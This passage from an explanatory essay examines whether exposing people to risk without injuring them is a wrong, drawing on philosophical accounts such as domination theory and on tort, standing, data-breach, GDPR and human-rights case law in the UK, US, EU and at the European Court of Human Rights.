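Maheshwari and Nyholm think these accounts miss part of what people object to. The father in Chandler whose son was nearly hit by a self-driving car complained about the danger, but his wife also complained that nobody had asked them. The companies had moved their tests to Arizona from states with stricter rules, such as California, and didn't have to consult residents.

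Maheshwari and Nyholm argue that imposing a risk can be wrong because it makes someone's safety depend on another person's power over them. They describe this as domination, an idea they take from the political philosopher Philip Pettit. On Pettit's view, to dominate someone is to have the power to interfere in their choices at will and with impunity. A slave with a kind master may be able to do as he likes, but he isn't free, because the master could interfere at any time.

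This explains why the same risk can be acceptable if a person chooses it and objectionable if someone else chooses it for them. A cleaner has no complaint against her employer if she catches a virus through her own carelessness, but she does if her employer alone decides whether to protect her. Money wouldn't change who makes the decisions, so Maheshwari and Nyholm instead propose giving people a say in which risks they face and a way to contest them. They would also add to Hansson's test the condition that a system of risk-taking must not involve domination, even if everyone gains from it.

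The account may count too many acts as domination. People who throw a frisbee in a park put others at slight risk without asking them. Maheshwari and Nyholm reply that such acts may involve some domination, but that their benefits often outweigh it. This reply is similar to McCarthy's about toast and has a similar weakness, since domination seems too serious a charge for throwing a frisbee.

One might also object that the cleaner's employer already dominated her, and that the risk was only a symptom of this. They answer that domination comes in degrees and can extend to more of a person's life. An employer who controls a worker's hours gains a new kind of power by also controlling whether she gets ill.

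Shooter is a harder case for them. If domination means having power, any housemate with a gun has power over Target every night, whether or not they use it. Shooter used that power on the night of the roulette, but it isn't obvious that this left Target any less free than before. Impunity is a problem too. If a hidden camera had filmed the game and Shooter was certain to go to prison, Shooter would have had much less impunity but would have wronged Target just as much. Domination is a better explanation of what companies and employers do to people over months or years than of a single reckless act.

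### Babies and people who never find out

None of these accounts requires the victim to know about the risk. Target has her rights while she sleeps, and Shooter couldn't have justified the game to her whether or not she asked. People can also be dominated without knowing it, though some of the effects that Maheshwari and Nyholm describe do require awareness. People who know that someone has power over them may flatter that person or go out of their way to avoid danger, but Target did neither.

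Pettit's theory is harder to apply to babies. Maheshwari and Nyholm discuss a parent who smokes in a small flat, and the Chinese researcher He Jiankui, who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of two embryos to make the resulting twins resistant to HIV. The ethicist Julian Savulescu objected that this exposed healthy babies to mutations that might cause cancer, and called it "genetic Russian Roulette". It would be strange to say that the main problem was the twins' loss of freedom, and Pettit intended his theory for relations between adults. Maheshwari and Nyholm accept this, and suggest that imposing a risk may be wrong for different reasons in different cases.

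Whether a right against risk covers babies depends on what the right is based on. Oberdiek bases it on autonomy, which babies don't yet have, while McCarthy and Bowen base it on people's interest in not being harmed, which babies share. A right can protect this interest even when no harm occurs, because it can require others to leave a margin of safety, so that a person would have been unhurt even if things had gone slightly differently.

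Smith's account applies to babies unchanged, since a baby's death in a game of roulette would need no special explanation. Hansson's does too, because a baby benefits from roads and hospitals but not from a parent's smoking. Contractualists need someone to object on the baby's behalf, as the parents did in the vaccine case.

Maheshwari's later account covers the most victims. If it is wrong to kill a baby, it is wrong to risk killing one, and the same goes for a sleeping dog, another of the cases that she and Nyholm found difficult. Her account doesn't identify which risks are acceptable, but Hansson's test largely does. Together they plausibly explain why Shooter and John act wrongly and a careful driver doesn't, without assuming that anyone is harmed.

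Hurd could accept much of this as an account of when people are culpable, but she would still deny that they owe anything to the people they endangered. In support, she says that courts have never awarded tort damages for risking harm without causing it.

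## Will courts award compensation for a risk that has not caused injury?

Courts usually refuse to award compensation for a risk that has not caused injury, so Hurd is nearly right about them. To win a negligence case, a claimant usually has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it by acting carelessly, and thereby caused them damage, meaning an actual injury or loss. Adar and Perry cite American judges who said that speeding is not a tort if nobody gets hurt, and that a pedestrian has no claim against every driver who might hit them. In 2008, the Supreme Court of Oregon dismissed a claim by a smoker who did not have lung cancer but said that cigarettes had raised her risk of it. The court held that a threat of future harm was not enough.

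If a risk counts as damage, the smoker could sue as soon as her risk rose, and the people John drove past could sue him the next morning. If it doesn't, they have no claim unless the risk leads to an injury or some other loss.

Some torts, such as battery, trespass and false imprisonment, don't require proof of loss, but they wouldn't help Target. Battery requires physical contact, and assault normally requires the victim to expect contact, which Target couldn't do because she was asleep.

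### Losing a chance of recovery

Courts have come closest to treating a risk as damage in medical cases, under a doctrine called loss of a chance. The leading English case is the House of Lords' *Gregg v. Scott* (2005). In 1994, Malcolm Gregg showed his doctor a lump under his left arm. The doctor told him it was harmless, but it was cancer, and the mistake delayed his treatment by nine months. Among patients like him, 42% survived for ten years free of the disease if treated promptly, compared with 25% if treated after a similar delay.

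When a court has to decide what happened in the past, or what would have happened if the defendant had been careful, it asks what is more likely than not. It treats anything above 50% as certain and ignores anything below. Gregg's chance of being cured was below 50% even before the mistake, so the trial judge found that he probably wouldn't have been cured even without it, and awarded him nothing. The Lords upheld that decision by three to two.

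The House of Lords had reached a similar result in 1987 in *Hotson*. A boy broke his hip when he fell out of a tree, and the hospital missed the fracture for five days. By then the joint was beyond repair. The trial judge found a 75% chance that the fall had already made this inevitable, and a 25% chance that prompt treatment would have saved the joint. He awarded the boy £11,500, a quarter of the full loss of £46,000. The Lords unanimously reversed the award. Whether enough blood vessels had survived the fall was already settled when the boy reached the hospital, and they probably hadn't, so the law treated him as having no chance left to lose.

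Lord Nicholls, who dissented in *Gregg*, thought this approach irrational. He argued that losing a 45% chance of recovery is as real a loss as losing a 55% chance, yet only the second patient is compensated, and in full. The doctor's duty to the first patient would be empty, because the doctor would owe no damages for breaking it. Lord Nicholls wanted to treat the lost chance itself as the damage. The patient would still have to prove that the mistake probably reduced their chance of recovery, but not that they would probably have recovered without it.

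Suppose the full damages for failing to recover are £100,000. The two rules give these awards:

| Chance of recovery before and after the mistake | All-or-nothing rule | Proportional rule |
|---|---|---|
| 55%, then 0% | £100,000 | £55,000 |
| 45%, then 0% | £0 | £45,000 |
| 42%, then 25% (Gregg) | £0 | £17,000 |

Many American states use the proportional rule. In *Herskovits* (1983), a late diagnosis of lung cancer cut a man's chance of surviving five years from 39% to 25%, and he died. The Supreme Court of Washington let his widow's claim go ahead, although he would probably have died anyway. In *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008), a doctor failed to diagnose a patient's stomach cancer. The jury valued the patient's death at $875,000 and found that he'd had a 37.5% chance of survival, so it awarded 37.5% of that sum, or $328,125. The highest court in Massachusetts upheld the award. Under the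 all-or-nothing rule, the family would have received nothing for the death.

Lord Hoffmann's main reason for rejecting Gregg's claim resembles Perry's argument about determinism. He said the law assumes that everything has a definite cause, even if nobody knows what it is. On this view, the course of Gregg's disease wasn't random, and perhaps Gregg's genes had already settled it when he first saw the doctor. The law deals with a court's lack of knowledge by making the claimant prove the case.

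But English courts do sometimes award compensation for lost chances. In 1911, a woman won damages because the organisers of a beauty competition had deprived her of the chance to be one of the winners. A client whose solicitor misses the deadline for bringing a case can also sue for the lost chance, even if the case would probably have failed. Lord Hoffmann suggested that the law treats human choices as free, unlike diseases, but he admitted that the distinction rests on policy. He added that a chance of making money can be a kind of property, like a lottery ticket. Lord Nicholls replied that the law would be a poor one if it protected a chance of money but not a chance of staying alive.

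Lord Nicholls is more convincing on this point, since a patient's prospects are no more a matter of ignorance than a litigant's. The main objection to his view is that the statistics can't show whether Gregg was one of the 42 patients in 100 who would have survived with prompt treatment. If courts pay everyone a percentage, they will pay too little to those whom the delay harmed and too much to those it didn't. Lord Nicholls accepted the logic of this objection but thought fairness justified using the statistics, because there would never be better evidence.

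Baroness Hale, who voted with the majority, was less sure than Lord Hoffmann that the earlier cases settled the matter. In *Hotson*, she said, the outcome was already determined when the boy reached the hospital, but in many other cases it is still open. She rejected the claim mainly because of the consequences of allowing it. People who can prove that carelessness probably caused them to lose a leg don't want a court to reduce their damages because it is only 70% sure. And since the point of good treatment is to improve a patient's chances, almost any medical mistake could lead to some liability. Lord Hoffmann thought a change with such large consequences for insurers and the National Health Service should be left to Parliament.

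In most of these cases, the patient had suffered an injury. The boy lost the use of his hip joint, and the two American patients died. The courts used the idea of a lost chance to address doubt about what had caused the injury, not to award compensation for a danger that had passed. The Massachusetts court expressly left open whether a patient could sue before death or another final injury occurred.

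Gregg came closer to claiming for a pure risk, although his cancer had spread during the delay. He claimed for his reduced chance of surviving ten years, but when the Lords gave judgment, more than ten years after his first appointment, he was still alive and his prospects seemed good. Under the proportional rule, he would have received compensation for a loss he probably hadn't suffered. Baroness Hale pointed out that he might have recovered some damages on ordinary principles for any extra pain the delay caused, but nobody had explored this at trial.

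The proportional rule may also get the sums wrong if courts pay only when the patient dies. Take 100 patients like Gregg, and assume that the delay helps none of them. With prompt treatment 42 would survive, but with the delay only 25 do, so the delay causes 17 deaths. If the families of the 75 who die each receive 17% of the value of a life, they receive the value of 12.75 lives in total, which is too little. The total reaches 17 only if the 25 survivors also receive 17% each. It makes sense to pay the survivors if the damage is the lost chance, because they lost it too. If the damage is the death, the fraction should be 17 out of 75, or about 23%. By using the smaller fraction but usually paying only when the patient has died, courts combine two different ideas of what they are compensating.

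### Dividing liability by share of risk

The all-or-nothing rule can work even worse when a company exposes a large number of people. In Handfield and Pisciotta's example, the carcinogenic chemical causes 50 of the 150 cancers among the 1,000 people exposed. Each patient can show only a one in three probability that the chemical caused their cancer, so the company pays nothing. But if the chemical had raised the risk from 10% to 21%, it would have caused 110 of 210 cancers. Every patient could then show slightly better than even odds that the chemical was the cause, and the company would have to pay all 210, including the 100 it hadn't harmed.

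British courts faced a version of this problem in cases of mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Doctors told the court in *Fairchild* (2002) that a single fibre probably starts the disease. The claimants had breathed asbestos while working for several employers, so none of them could prove which employer had exposed them to that fibre. The House of Lords made an exception for them, holding that an employer could be liable for carelessly increasing the risk.

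In *Barker v Corus* (2006), the court had to decide how much each employer should pay. Barker had worked with asbestos for two employers and while self-employed. The majority held each employer liable only for its share of the risk, which depended on how long and how heavily it had exposed him. If the full damages were £200,000 and an employer was responsible for 30% of the exposure, it would pay £60,000. If the other employers had gone out of business without insurance, the family would get nothing more.

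Lord Hoffmann reasoned that if the employers were liable for creating a risk, the risk was the damage, and that a risk, unlike a cancer, can be divided. But he added that this applied only once a worker had developed the disease, so a healthy colleague with the same exposure would have no claim. It is hard to see how the same exposure could be damage in one worker and not in the other unless the cancer is what matters. Baroness Hale agreed with dividing the liability but not with calling the risk the damage, and her view seems to explain the result better.

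Parliament reversed *Barker* for mesothelioma less than three months later. Under the Compensation Act 2006, a worker or their family can recover the full sum from any one of the responsible employers, who can then try to recover part of it from the others. The dispute was mainly about who should bear the loss when an employer had disappeared, and Parliament decided that the families should not.

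McCarthy's theory, which Handfield and Pisciotta defend, allows for both arrangements. McCarthy holds that anyone who infringes another person's right against risk owes compensation for the risk, but that there are several ways to pay it. One is to wait until an injury occurs and then charge each wrongdoer according to their share of the risk, as in *Barker*. Handfield and Pisciotta compare this to an American case from 1948 in which two hunters fired carelessly in a man's direction and he couldn't prove which of them had hit him. If the hunters had created equal risks, each would pay half. But courts need to know how large a risk each person created, and often there is no good evidence.

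### Exposed but not ill

In *Rothwell* (2007), the House of Lords heard claims from workers who had been exposed to asbestos but had not yet become ill from it. They had pleural plaques, small areas of scarring on the membrane around the lungs. Plaques hardly ever cause symptoms and don't turn into cancer, but they show that asbestos has entered the body, and the men were anxious about what might follow. They argued that the plaques, the risk of future disease and the anxiety together amounted to damage. The Lords held that these did not amount to damage, either separately or together. One of the men had developed clinical depression, but he lost too, because his employer couldn't reasonably have foreseen it.

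Bnefsi (2023) writes in *Ways to Reform the Law* that, under English law, a risk matters only in working out the damages for some other injury. A small injury can therefore greatly increase the damages a person can claim. Suppose two men face the same risk of cancer, but one also has mild asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs that makes him slightly breathless. The man with asbestosis can claim for both the breathlessness and the risk of cancer, while the other can claim nothing. The United States Supreme Court has similarly allowed railway workers with asbestosis, but not those who are still healthy, to recover damages for their fear of cancer.

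The Scottish Parliament reversed *Rothwell* in 2009, and Northern Ireland followed in 2011. Both did so by making plaques count as an injury. Neither law allowed people to sue for the risk alone, so a worker who had breathed just as much asbestos but had no plaques still couldn't claim.

In *Atlantic Lottery v. Babstock* (2020), Canadian claimants sought the defendant's profits instead of compensation. They said its video lottery terminals were dangerous and addictive, but did not try to prove that any particular player had suffered a loss. The Supreme Court of Canada rejected the claim. It held that a person has a right not to suffer damage from someone else's carelessness, but no right to be free from the prospect of damage. Without damage, the negligence was not complete, so the players had no claim to the profits.

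American claimants have had more success asking for the cost of medical tests. In *Ayers v. Jackson Township* (1987), a town's landfill had polluted the wells of 339 residents. The Supreme Court of New Jersey upheld an award of about $8.2 million for regular check-ups but refused to compensate the residents for their increased risk of disease, which nobody had been able to quantify. A court can award the cost of check-ups without putting a price on the risk, because it only has to decide whether a doctor would sensibly recommend them.

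The federal Supreme Court was more cautious in 1997. Michael Buckley, a railway pipe fitter, had worked with asbestos for three years, and his experts put his added risk of dying from cancer at 1% to 5%. He had no symptoms. The Court rejected his claim for emotional distress and refused him a lump sum for future tests, though, as Adar and Perry note, it did not rule out that other claimants could recover such costs.

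State courts have continued to disagree. West Virginia's highest court held in 1999 that a claim for medical monitoring doesn't require a present physical injury. In *Donovan v. Philip Morris* (2009), the Massachusetts court allowed healthy long-term smokers to seek regular lung scans, provided that smoking had caused bodily changes, even microscopic ones, that substantially raised their risk of cancer. In *Brown v. Saint-Gobain* (2023), a case about a plastics factory that had contaminated local drinking water, the Supreme Court of New Hampshire held that people without a present injury couldn't recover the cost of monitoring.

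Even the courts that award the cost of medical tests are compensating people for the money they spent, not for the risk itself. Target would have lost money in the same way if she had found out about the game and bought a lock. Perry could support these awards and still hold that exposure itself harms nobody. People who never learn that they were in danger receive nothing, because they don't pay for any tests.

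A few American courts have awarded damages for the risk of a future disease, reduced according to how likely the disease is. Bnefsi finds that such awards are rare and that the claimant has usually already suffered some physical injury. In 2002, for example, the Supreme Court of Illinois allowed a patient to recover damages for the risk of an unlikely future injury after doctors had mishandled a catheter in her chest. The jury had awarded $500,000 for that risk. But Al-Obaidi (2026) writes in *Infliction of Precarity* that courts still deny recovery in principle for a risk that has not produced some familiar harm, such as physical injury, financial loss or emotional distress.

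### Two proposals for change

Adar and Perry, who think a careless act wrongs the people it endangers, would abolish the damage requirement. They argue that it contradicts the rest of negligence law, under which the careless act breaches the duty of care before any injury occurs. A court that rejects a claim because there was no injury is in effect denying that there was a breach.

Adar and Perry argue that a driver's duty is to keep the risk to others at a reasonable level, so a drunk driver breaches it as soon as he sets off. Someone might object that the duty is not to injure people through carelessness, so nobody breaches it until an injury occurs. Adar and Perry answer that the law has never required drivers to avoid every injury.

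That is a good account of what drivers owe other people, and it fits the view that John wronged the people he passed without harming them. But it doesn't show that they should be able to sue. Baroness Hale accepted in *Gregg* that some wrongs are actionable without damage, but she thought the purpose of tort law was to compensate people, and that the criminal law should punish and deter carelessness. On her view, the law can accept that John breached a duty to the pedestrians and still deal with him only through the criminal law.

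Adar and Perry don't claim that risk is a harm, and they accept that a court can't compensate someone who has lost nothing. They propose other remedies:

- a token sum to acknowledge that the defendant violated the claimant's rights
- punitive damages, if the defendant's conduct was outrageous
- the money the defendant saved by not taking precautions
- a sum equal to the expected harm, which is the probability of the injury multiplied by its size

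If a court valued a life at $6 million, the last of these would make Shooter pay Target $1 million for a single round. John's drive had perhaps a one in 10,000 chance of killing somebody, so he would owe $600, divided among everyone he had endangered. Adar and Perry see this remedy as a way to deter people from taking unreasonable risks, but recommend using it cautiously because expected harm is hard to estimate.

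Al-Obaidi argues instead that some risks do injure people, by harming their dignity and in particular their interest in a life secure from "persistent and escalated vulnerability". Al-Obaidi would let people sue for "infliction of precarity" even if no other injury followed.

Bnefsi's dissertation sets out a claim of the same name in more detail. The claimant would have to prove that the defendant acted intentionally, recklessly or negligently and created a persistent risk that was greater than the normal risks of the activity and would make a reasonable person feel vulnerable. If the police pull over a drunk driver, the risk he created has ended, so the people he passed would have no claim. But a bus driver who drinks on every shift repeatedly exposes regular passengers to risk, and they could sue.

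Bnefsi's main example is the 2023 train derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, which released toxic chemicals. Residents remained at risk after the accident because the chemicals stayed in the soil and in their bodies. Juries would decide how much to award, as they already do for pain or false imprisonment, which also have no market price.

The argument depends on the claim that being able to protect ourselves from harm is part of wellbeing. Bnefsi argues by analogy that people are worse off if someone stops them from realising their potential, so they must also be worse off if someone stops them from securing their lives against danger. But a person who can't realise their potential misses out on things they might have had, such as a career, whereas a person who can't guard against a danger that never arrives loses nothing they would otherwise have had.

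Requiring the risk to be persistent also gives odd results. A resident with an extra 1% chance of cancer over 20 years could sue, while Target, who faced a one in six chance of dying within seconds, couldn't, because Shooter played only once. If risk is bad for people in itself, Target's was surely worse. The requirement makes more sense if it is a practical way to limit the number of claims, or if a lasting danger hurts people because they have to live with it.

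### Should people have to wait?

Suppose a company carelessly exposes 1,000 workers to a chemical that gives each a 1% chance of cancer, and full damages for each case of cancer are $1 million. About ten workers will fall ill. If the courts wait and can identify those ten, the company pays each of them $1 million. If the courts award compensation for the risk immediately, the company pays each of the 1,000 workers $10,000. The total is $10 million either way, but when workers are compensated for the risk, $9.9 million goes to the 990 who stay healthy, and the ten who fall ill each get a hundredth of their full damages.

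Paying early also means hearing 1,000 claims instead of ten. These claims may be harder to decide, because a court has less evidence about the size of a risk before anyone has fallen ill. And if the company can't afford to pay everyone, payments to healthy workers may use up the money before the sick ones need it. The Supreme Court worried about this in Buckley's case. In *Gregg*, Baroness Hale made a related point about English courts, which normally settle damages once and for all. If they allowed claims for exposure alone, they would have to either award a modest sum for anxiety or wait and see who became ill.

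Adar and Perry think there would be fewer claims than critics fear. Most people never find out that a passing driver was careless, and most who do won't sue. When many people know about the same danger, they can bring a single class action. To stop defendants from paying twice, Adar and Perry would make each person choose between suing for the risk and waiting to sue for the injury. They admit that this is harsh. A worker who took $10,000 for the risk at 30 could not sue again after developing cancer at 50.

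Handfield and Pisciotta show that courts can wait for an injury and still compensate the workers who stay healthy. On McCarthy's theory, a guarantee of full compensation for any injury is itself compensation for the risk. Each worker has a 1% chance of losing $1 million to injury but would receive $1 million in that case, so their prospects are as good as before the exposure. The workers who stay healthy receive no money, but they had the guarantee all along. On this view, ordinary negligence law already compensates people for risks, even though courts award damages only when someone is injured.

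This defence of waiting depends on the guarantee being worth something. It is worth little if the company may go bankrupt or if the workers won't be able to prove what caused their cancer, as the mesothelioma cases show, and nothing to someone who would be dead before they could collect. Handfield and Pisciotta discuss a hospital visitor, Jones, whom scientists accidentally expose to radiation, giving her a small chance of an incurable cancer. If she gets the cancer, no sum of money will make up for it. But she might have agreed beforehand to run the risk for a reasonable fee, so paying her that fee now may be the only way to compensate her properly. The same is true of Target, who would have gained nothing from a promise of damages if the gun had fired.

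A compromise would make careless people pay for the risks they create but give the money only to those who get hurt. In Handfield and Pisciotta's example, ten people drive cars, and each imposes a 5% risk of a $200 injury on each of the other nine. Each driver is liable for nine contributions of $10, and an injured driver receives the full $200. A driver who injures nobody would owe as much as an equally careless driver who injures someone. The legal scholar Christopher Schroeder has proposed a fund that works much like this. Adar and Perry object that it would be extremely expensive to run and that the payments would be more like fines than damages.

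The case for waiting is strong when money can largely repair the injury and the defendant will still be able to pay, but much weaker for fatal risks like Jones's. These objections all concern money, so they don't apply to Adar and Perry's suggestion that courts should order people to stop creating unreasonable risks. One order can protect everyone exposed, it costs the defendant no more than the precautions they should have taken anyway, and nobody gets a windfall. Courts don't currently issue such orders in negligence cases, because the tort of negligence isn't complete until someone suffers damage. In theory, a court can issue an order to prevent a future tort, but the claimant has to show that harm is very likely. Buckley's employer admitted that it had negligently exposed him to asbestos, but he could not have used the law of negligence to make it stop while he was still working there.

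## When does the law act before anyone is injured?

Buckley couldn't use negligence law to make his employer stop, but much of the law lets officials act before anyone is injured. An inspector can close an unsafe mine before the roof falls in, and the police can arrest a drunk driver who has hit nobody, without having to decide whether the danger was itself a harm.

Mill's principle that the state may restrict people only to prevent harm to others can allow the law to act before anyone is injured. A ban on Russian roulette, for example, prevents deaths even though most rounds kill nobody. Lin (2006), in *The Unifying Role of Harm in Environmental Law*, treats the principle as a test of when the state has the power to act, which leaves open whether it should. Lin observes that American environmental law has mostly reacted to harm already seen. Manufacturers may generally sell a chemical until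 someone shows that it is dangerous. The Environmental Protection Agency ended the use of DDT on crops only in 1972, and didn't try to ban most asbestos products until 1989. Medicines and pesticides are exceptions, because companies need approval before selling them.

Private citizens who want a court to deal with a risk face more obstacles than regulators do, especially in U.S. federal courts.

### Suing over a risk in the United States

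The American constitution lets federal courts decide only "cases" and "controversies". The Supreme Court takes this to mean that a claimant must have standing. They must show that they have suffered a real injury or that one is imminent, that the defendant probably caused it, and that a ruling in their favour would probably help. If they can't, the court dismisses the case without deciding whether the defendant broke the law.

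In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a law that let the government intercept the communications of foreigners abroad. They said it was reasonably likely that the government would intercept their own calls. The U.S. Supreme Court held that they had no standing to sue, because a threatened injury must be "certainly impending". For that injury to happen, the government would have had to target one of their contacts, rely on this law rather than another, get a judge's approval, succeed in intercepting the contact's communications, and intercept one that included a claimant. Some of the claimants had paid to travel abroad to talk in person, but the Court held that people can't create standing by spending money to avoid a harm that isn't imminent.

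In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), Thomas Robins sued a website over a profile that wrongly described him as a married, well-off father with a graduate degree. He sued under a federal law that allows damages without proof of loss. The Supreme Court held that breaking the law wasn't enough by itself, because the injury also had to be "concrete", meaning real. A wrong postcode, for example, would hardly hurt anyone. But the Court added that a risk of real harm could sometimes count as a concrete injury.

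Five years later, the Court ruled out most of what it had left open. TransUnion, one of the three big American credit agencies, sold a service that warned businesses if a customer's name matched one on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other threats to national security. The service compared only first and last names, so it flagged many innocent people. A car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because of the alert. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with alerts in their files.

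In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Court held that 1,853 of these people had standing because TransUnion had sent reports on them to potential creditors during the seven months at issue. The Court reasoned that telling a business that someone may be a terrorist does much the same harm as defamation, for which courts have long awarded damages. The other 6,332 had equally misleading alerts, but TransUnion had kept theirs on file. The Court compared these alerts to a defamatory letter left in the writer's desk drawer and held that they had harmed nobody.

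The 6,332 people also argued that TransUnion could have sent out their reports at any time. The Court replied that people can sue for an order to prevent a harm if the risk of it is imminent and substantial, but can't sue for damages over the risk alone. Class Defense Blog's *Supreme Court Adopts Robust View of Article III Standing Limitations in TransUnion* (2021) recounts the Court's example of someone driving a quarter of a mile ahead of a reckless driver who never hits them. The Court thought the person in front, who is in much the same position as the people John passed, had nothing to sue for.

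The two remedies differ because courts grant them at different times. An order can still prevent injury while the danger lasts. Once the danger has passed without injury, there is nothing for damages to compensate unless the danger was itself a loss. The Court assumed that it wasn't, which Finkelstein would dispute. The Court made an exception for people whom the risk had harmed in some other way, perhaps by causing emotional distress, but the 6,332 hadn't claimed this.

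According to SCOTUSblog's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, the vote was five to four. Justice Kagan, who dissented, did not think it speculative that a company that sells credit reports would sell these. Her view has some support, since TransUnion had sent out nearly 23% of the reports within seven months.

### Stolen data

The rule is hard to apply to data thefts. In some cases, a hacker has taken someone's name and Social Security number, which Americans use to identify themselves to employers and banks, but nothing else has happened yet. JOLT Digest, from Harvard's law and technology journal, describes an "avalanche" of litigation over such thefts since *TransUnion*. The regional federal appeals courts disagree about these cases.

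In the Second Circuit's *Bohnak v. Marsh & McLennan Companies, Inc.* (2023), hackers had stolen the Social Security number of a former employee, Nancy Bohnak, but as far as anyone knew, they hadn't used it. The court let her claim damages because exposing her data to a criminal resembled the public disclosure of private facts, an established tort, and because she had lost time and money protecting herself against the risk. To decide whether the risk was serious enough, the court asked whether the hackers had targeted the data, whether anyone had misused other data from the same theft, and how sensitive the data was. A targeted theft of Social Security numbers was enough, even without known misuse.

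Judge Lynch (2023) reached a similar result for the First Circuit in *Webb v. Injured Workers Pharmacy, LLC*. After hackers broke into a pharmacy's records, somebody used Alexsis Webb's details to file a false tax return, which was an injury in itself. Nobody had misused Marsclette Charley's details, but she could still claim damages because she faced a substantial risk of misuse and had spent time she could have put to profitable use on checking her accounts.

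When the loss is time and money, the court is compensating the person for what they did in response to the risk, as courts do when they award the cost of medical tests.

The Fourth Circuit is stricter. Hackers took the driver's licence numbers of nearly three million people from an insurer, and four of the victims sued. Two had found their numbers on the dark web, an anonymous part of the internet where criminals trade stolen data. In *Holmes v. Elephant Insurance Company*, Judge Richardson (2025) held that these two had already suffered an injury, because information they had good reason to guard was now open to the public. The other two couldn't sue, because there was no sign that the hackers had shown their numbers to anyone else.

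None of the four could rely on the risk of fraud. Under an earlier Fourth Circuit decision, even a 33% chance of identity theft isn't a substantial risk. A fraudster would have to obtain a particular licence number, combine it with other details about the same person, and do both before the number changed. Even if each of these three steps had a 60% chance of happening, given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be only about 22% (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). Richardson also refused to count the time and worry of the two people whose numbers hadn't appeared online, because anyone can spend an hour guarding against even a remote danger.

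A fixed percentage is a strange test if it ignores how bad the injury would be. Target had about a 17% chance of dying, which is about half the figure the Fourth Circuit thought too low for identity theft. Richardson mentioned in a footnote that courts might consider expected harm instead, so that a graver injury would need a lower probability, but left open both this and whether the 33% figure applies outside data cases. Mealey's *High Court Dismisses Cert Petition Seeking Review Of Data Breach Standing Decision* (2026) reported that the parties had settled and the Supreme Court had dismissed a request to review the ruling, so the Court won't answer these questions in this case.

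The disagreement has continued in 2026. The Eleventh Circuit typically requires a plausible allegation that someone misused the data, and the law firm Orrick (2026) describes a trial court that dismissed a claim for lacking one. Elbert, Rozen and Kiefer (2026) report in *Ninth Circuit Holds Disclosure of Health Information Can Establish Standing* that the Ninth Circuit held that disclosing sensitive health information is enough for standing. According to Law360's *9th Circ. Says AmeriBen Data Breach Enough To Allege Injury*, the court revived a suit against a company that administers health plans, even though the information might seem "mundane".

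Waiting for an injury can make it harder to prove what caused it. Inside Class Actions' *First Circuit Scrutinizes Causation Issues to Find No Article III Standing* (2026) describes a patient of a hospital in Puerto Rico that suffered a ransomware attack in 2019. Somebody opened a phone account in her name, which was a real injury. If she had sued before discovering it, she would have had no fraud to cite. But she discovered it more than four years after the attack and couldn't show that the two were connected, so the court dismissed her case.

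*TransUnion* suggests that people at risk should ask for an order instead of money, but an order rarely helps after a data theft. Lynch pointed out that better security at the pharmacy would do nothing about the data that thieves already had. It would only guard against another theft, and the pharmacy faced about the same risk of that as any other company holding data. Richardson relied on the case of Adolph Lyons, whom Los Angeles police had put in a chokehold at a traffic stop. In 1983, the Supreme Court refused him an order restricting chokeholds because he couldn't show that the police would probably use one illegally on him again, even though they would certainly do so to someone.

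State laws can set similar limits. California's unfair competition law, for example, normally requires private claimants to show that they have already lost money or property, so a warning about future harm isn't enough on its own.

### Fear and loss of control in Europe

European courts are more willing to compensate people for fear. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets anyone claim compensation for "material or non-material damage" they suffer because an organisation broke the rules.

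In 2019, hackers broke into the systems of Bulgaria's tax agency and published data about more than six million people. One of the people affected claimed about €510 for the fear that someone might misuse the data, even for blackmail or kidnapping. In case C-340/21, the Court of Justice of the European Union held in December 2023 that fear of misuse can itself be damage, even if no misuse has occurred. The national court must check that the fear is well founded.

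Six weeks later, the Court set a limit in case C-687/21. Staff at a German electronics shop had mistakenly given a customer's new appliance, along with papers showing the buyer's income and bank details, to someone who had jumped the queue. They got everything back within about half an hour, apparently before anyone had read the papers. The Court held that the buyer's fear of misuse isn't damage if no outsider has seen the data, because the risk is then purely hypothetical.

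These rulings treat the fear as damage, but not the risk itself. If two people's data are in the same stolen file and both face the same chance of fraud, but only one of them worries about it, only that person can claim.

Germany's Federal Court of Justice removed this difference in November 2024. Unknown people had used a Facebook search function to match phone numbers to profiles, and in 2021 they published data about some 533 million users. The court held that losing control of one's data, even briefly, is damage. A claimant doesn't have to prove misuse or fear, though fear can increase the award. The court suggested that about €100 might be appropriate for the loss of control alone.

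This is close to Richardson's reasoning about the dark web, because in both cases the claimant has already lost control of some information, whether or not fraud follows. Perry could object that control over a phone number matters mainly because it protects people from fraud and nuisance calls, so losing it is no more harmful than losing safety. But privacy may also matter in itself, though this is easier to believe about medical records than about a phone number.

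Later cases have mostly developed the rule about fear. In 2025, the English Court of Appeal revived the claims of several hundred current and former police officers whose pension statements had gone to old addresses. Most couldn't show that anyone had opened the envelope, but the court held that they could still claim if they had good reason to fear misuse. In *Quirin Privatbank* (2025), a bank sent a message about a job applicant's salary negotiations to someone who knew the applicant. The Court of Justice held that fear and annoyance can be damage if the claimant proves these feelings and their consequences. It also held that the GDPR gives people no right to a court order against future breaches, although national law may provide one. This is almost the reverse of *TransUnion*, under which a risk can support an order but not damages.

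### A danger to life near Naples

In *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights went further than the data cases. For decades, criminal groups and others had illegally dumped, buried and burned waste across 90 municipalities in Campania, where about 2.9 million people live. Residents complained that Italy had violated their right to life by failing to protect them.

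Complaints about the right to life usually follow a death, but the Court held that these residents could complain while they were still alive because the pollution posed a "sufficiently serious, genuine and ascertainable" risk to life, which it was willing to call imminent. They didn't have to prove that the waste had made any of them ill. Italy had known about the problem for many years, and the Court held that scientific uncertainty about the effects on a particular person didn't excuse the state from acting.

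"Imminent" means something different here than in the Fourth Circuit. The residents of Campania might live with the danger for decades, and nobody had to show that their chance of dying from it was above 33%, or put any figure on it. The difference is partly due to the stakes, since a life, unlike a licence number, can't be replaced. It is also due to the defendant being a state, which has a duty to protect its people from known dangers and can breach that duty before anyone dies.

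The Court accepted complaints from residents of the municipalities that the Italian government had listed as affected, but rejected those from people living elsewhere and from several associations. The list was a practical way to decide which group to count people in. It can't have been exact, because someone living just outside the boundary may have faced more danger than someone at the far end of a listed town.

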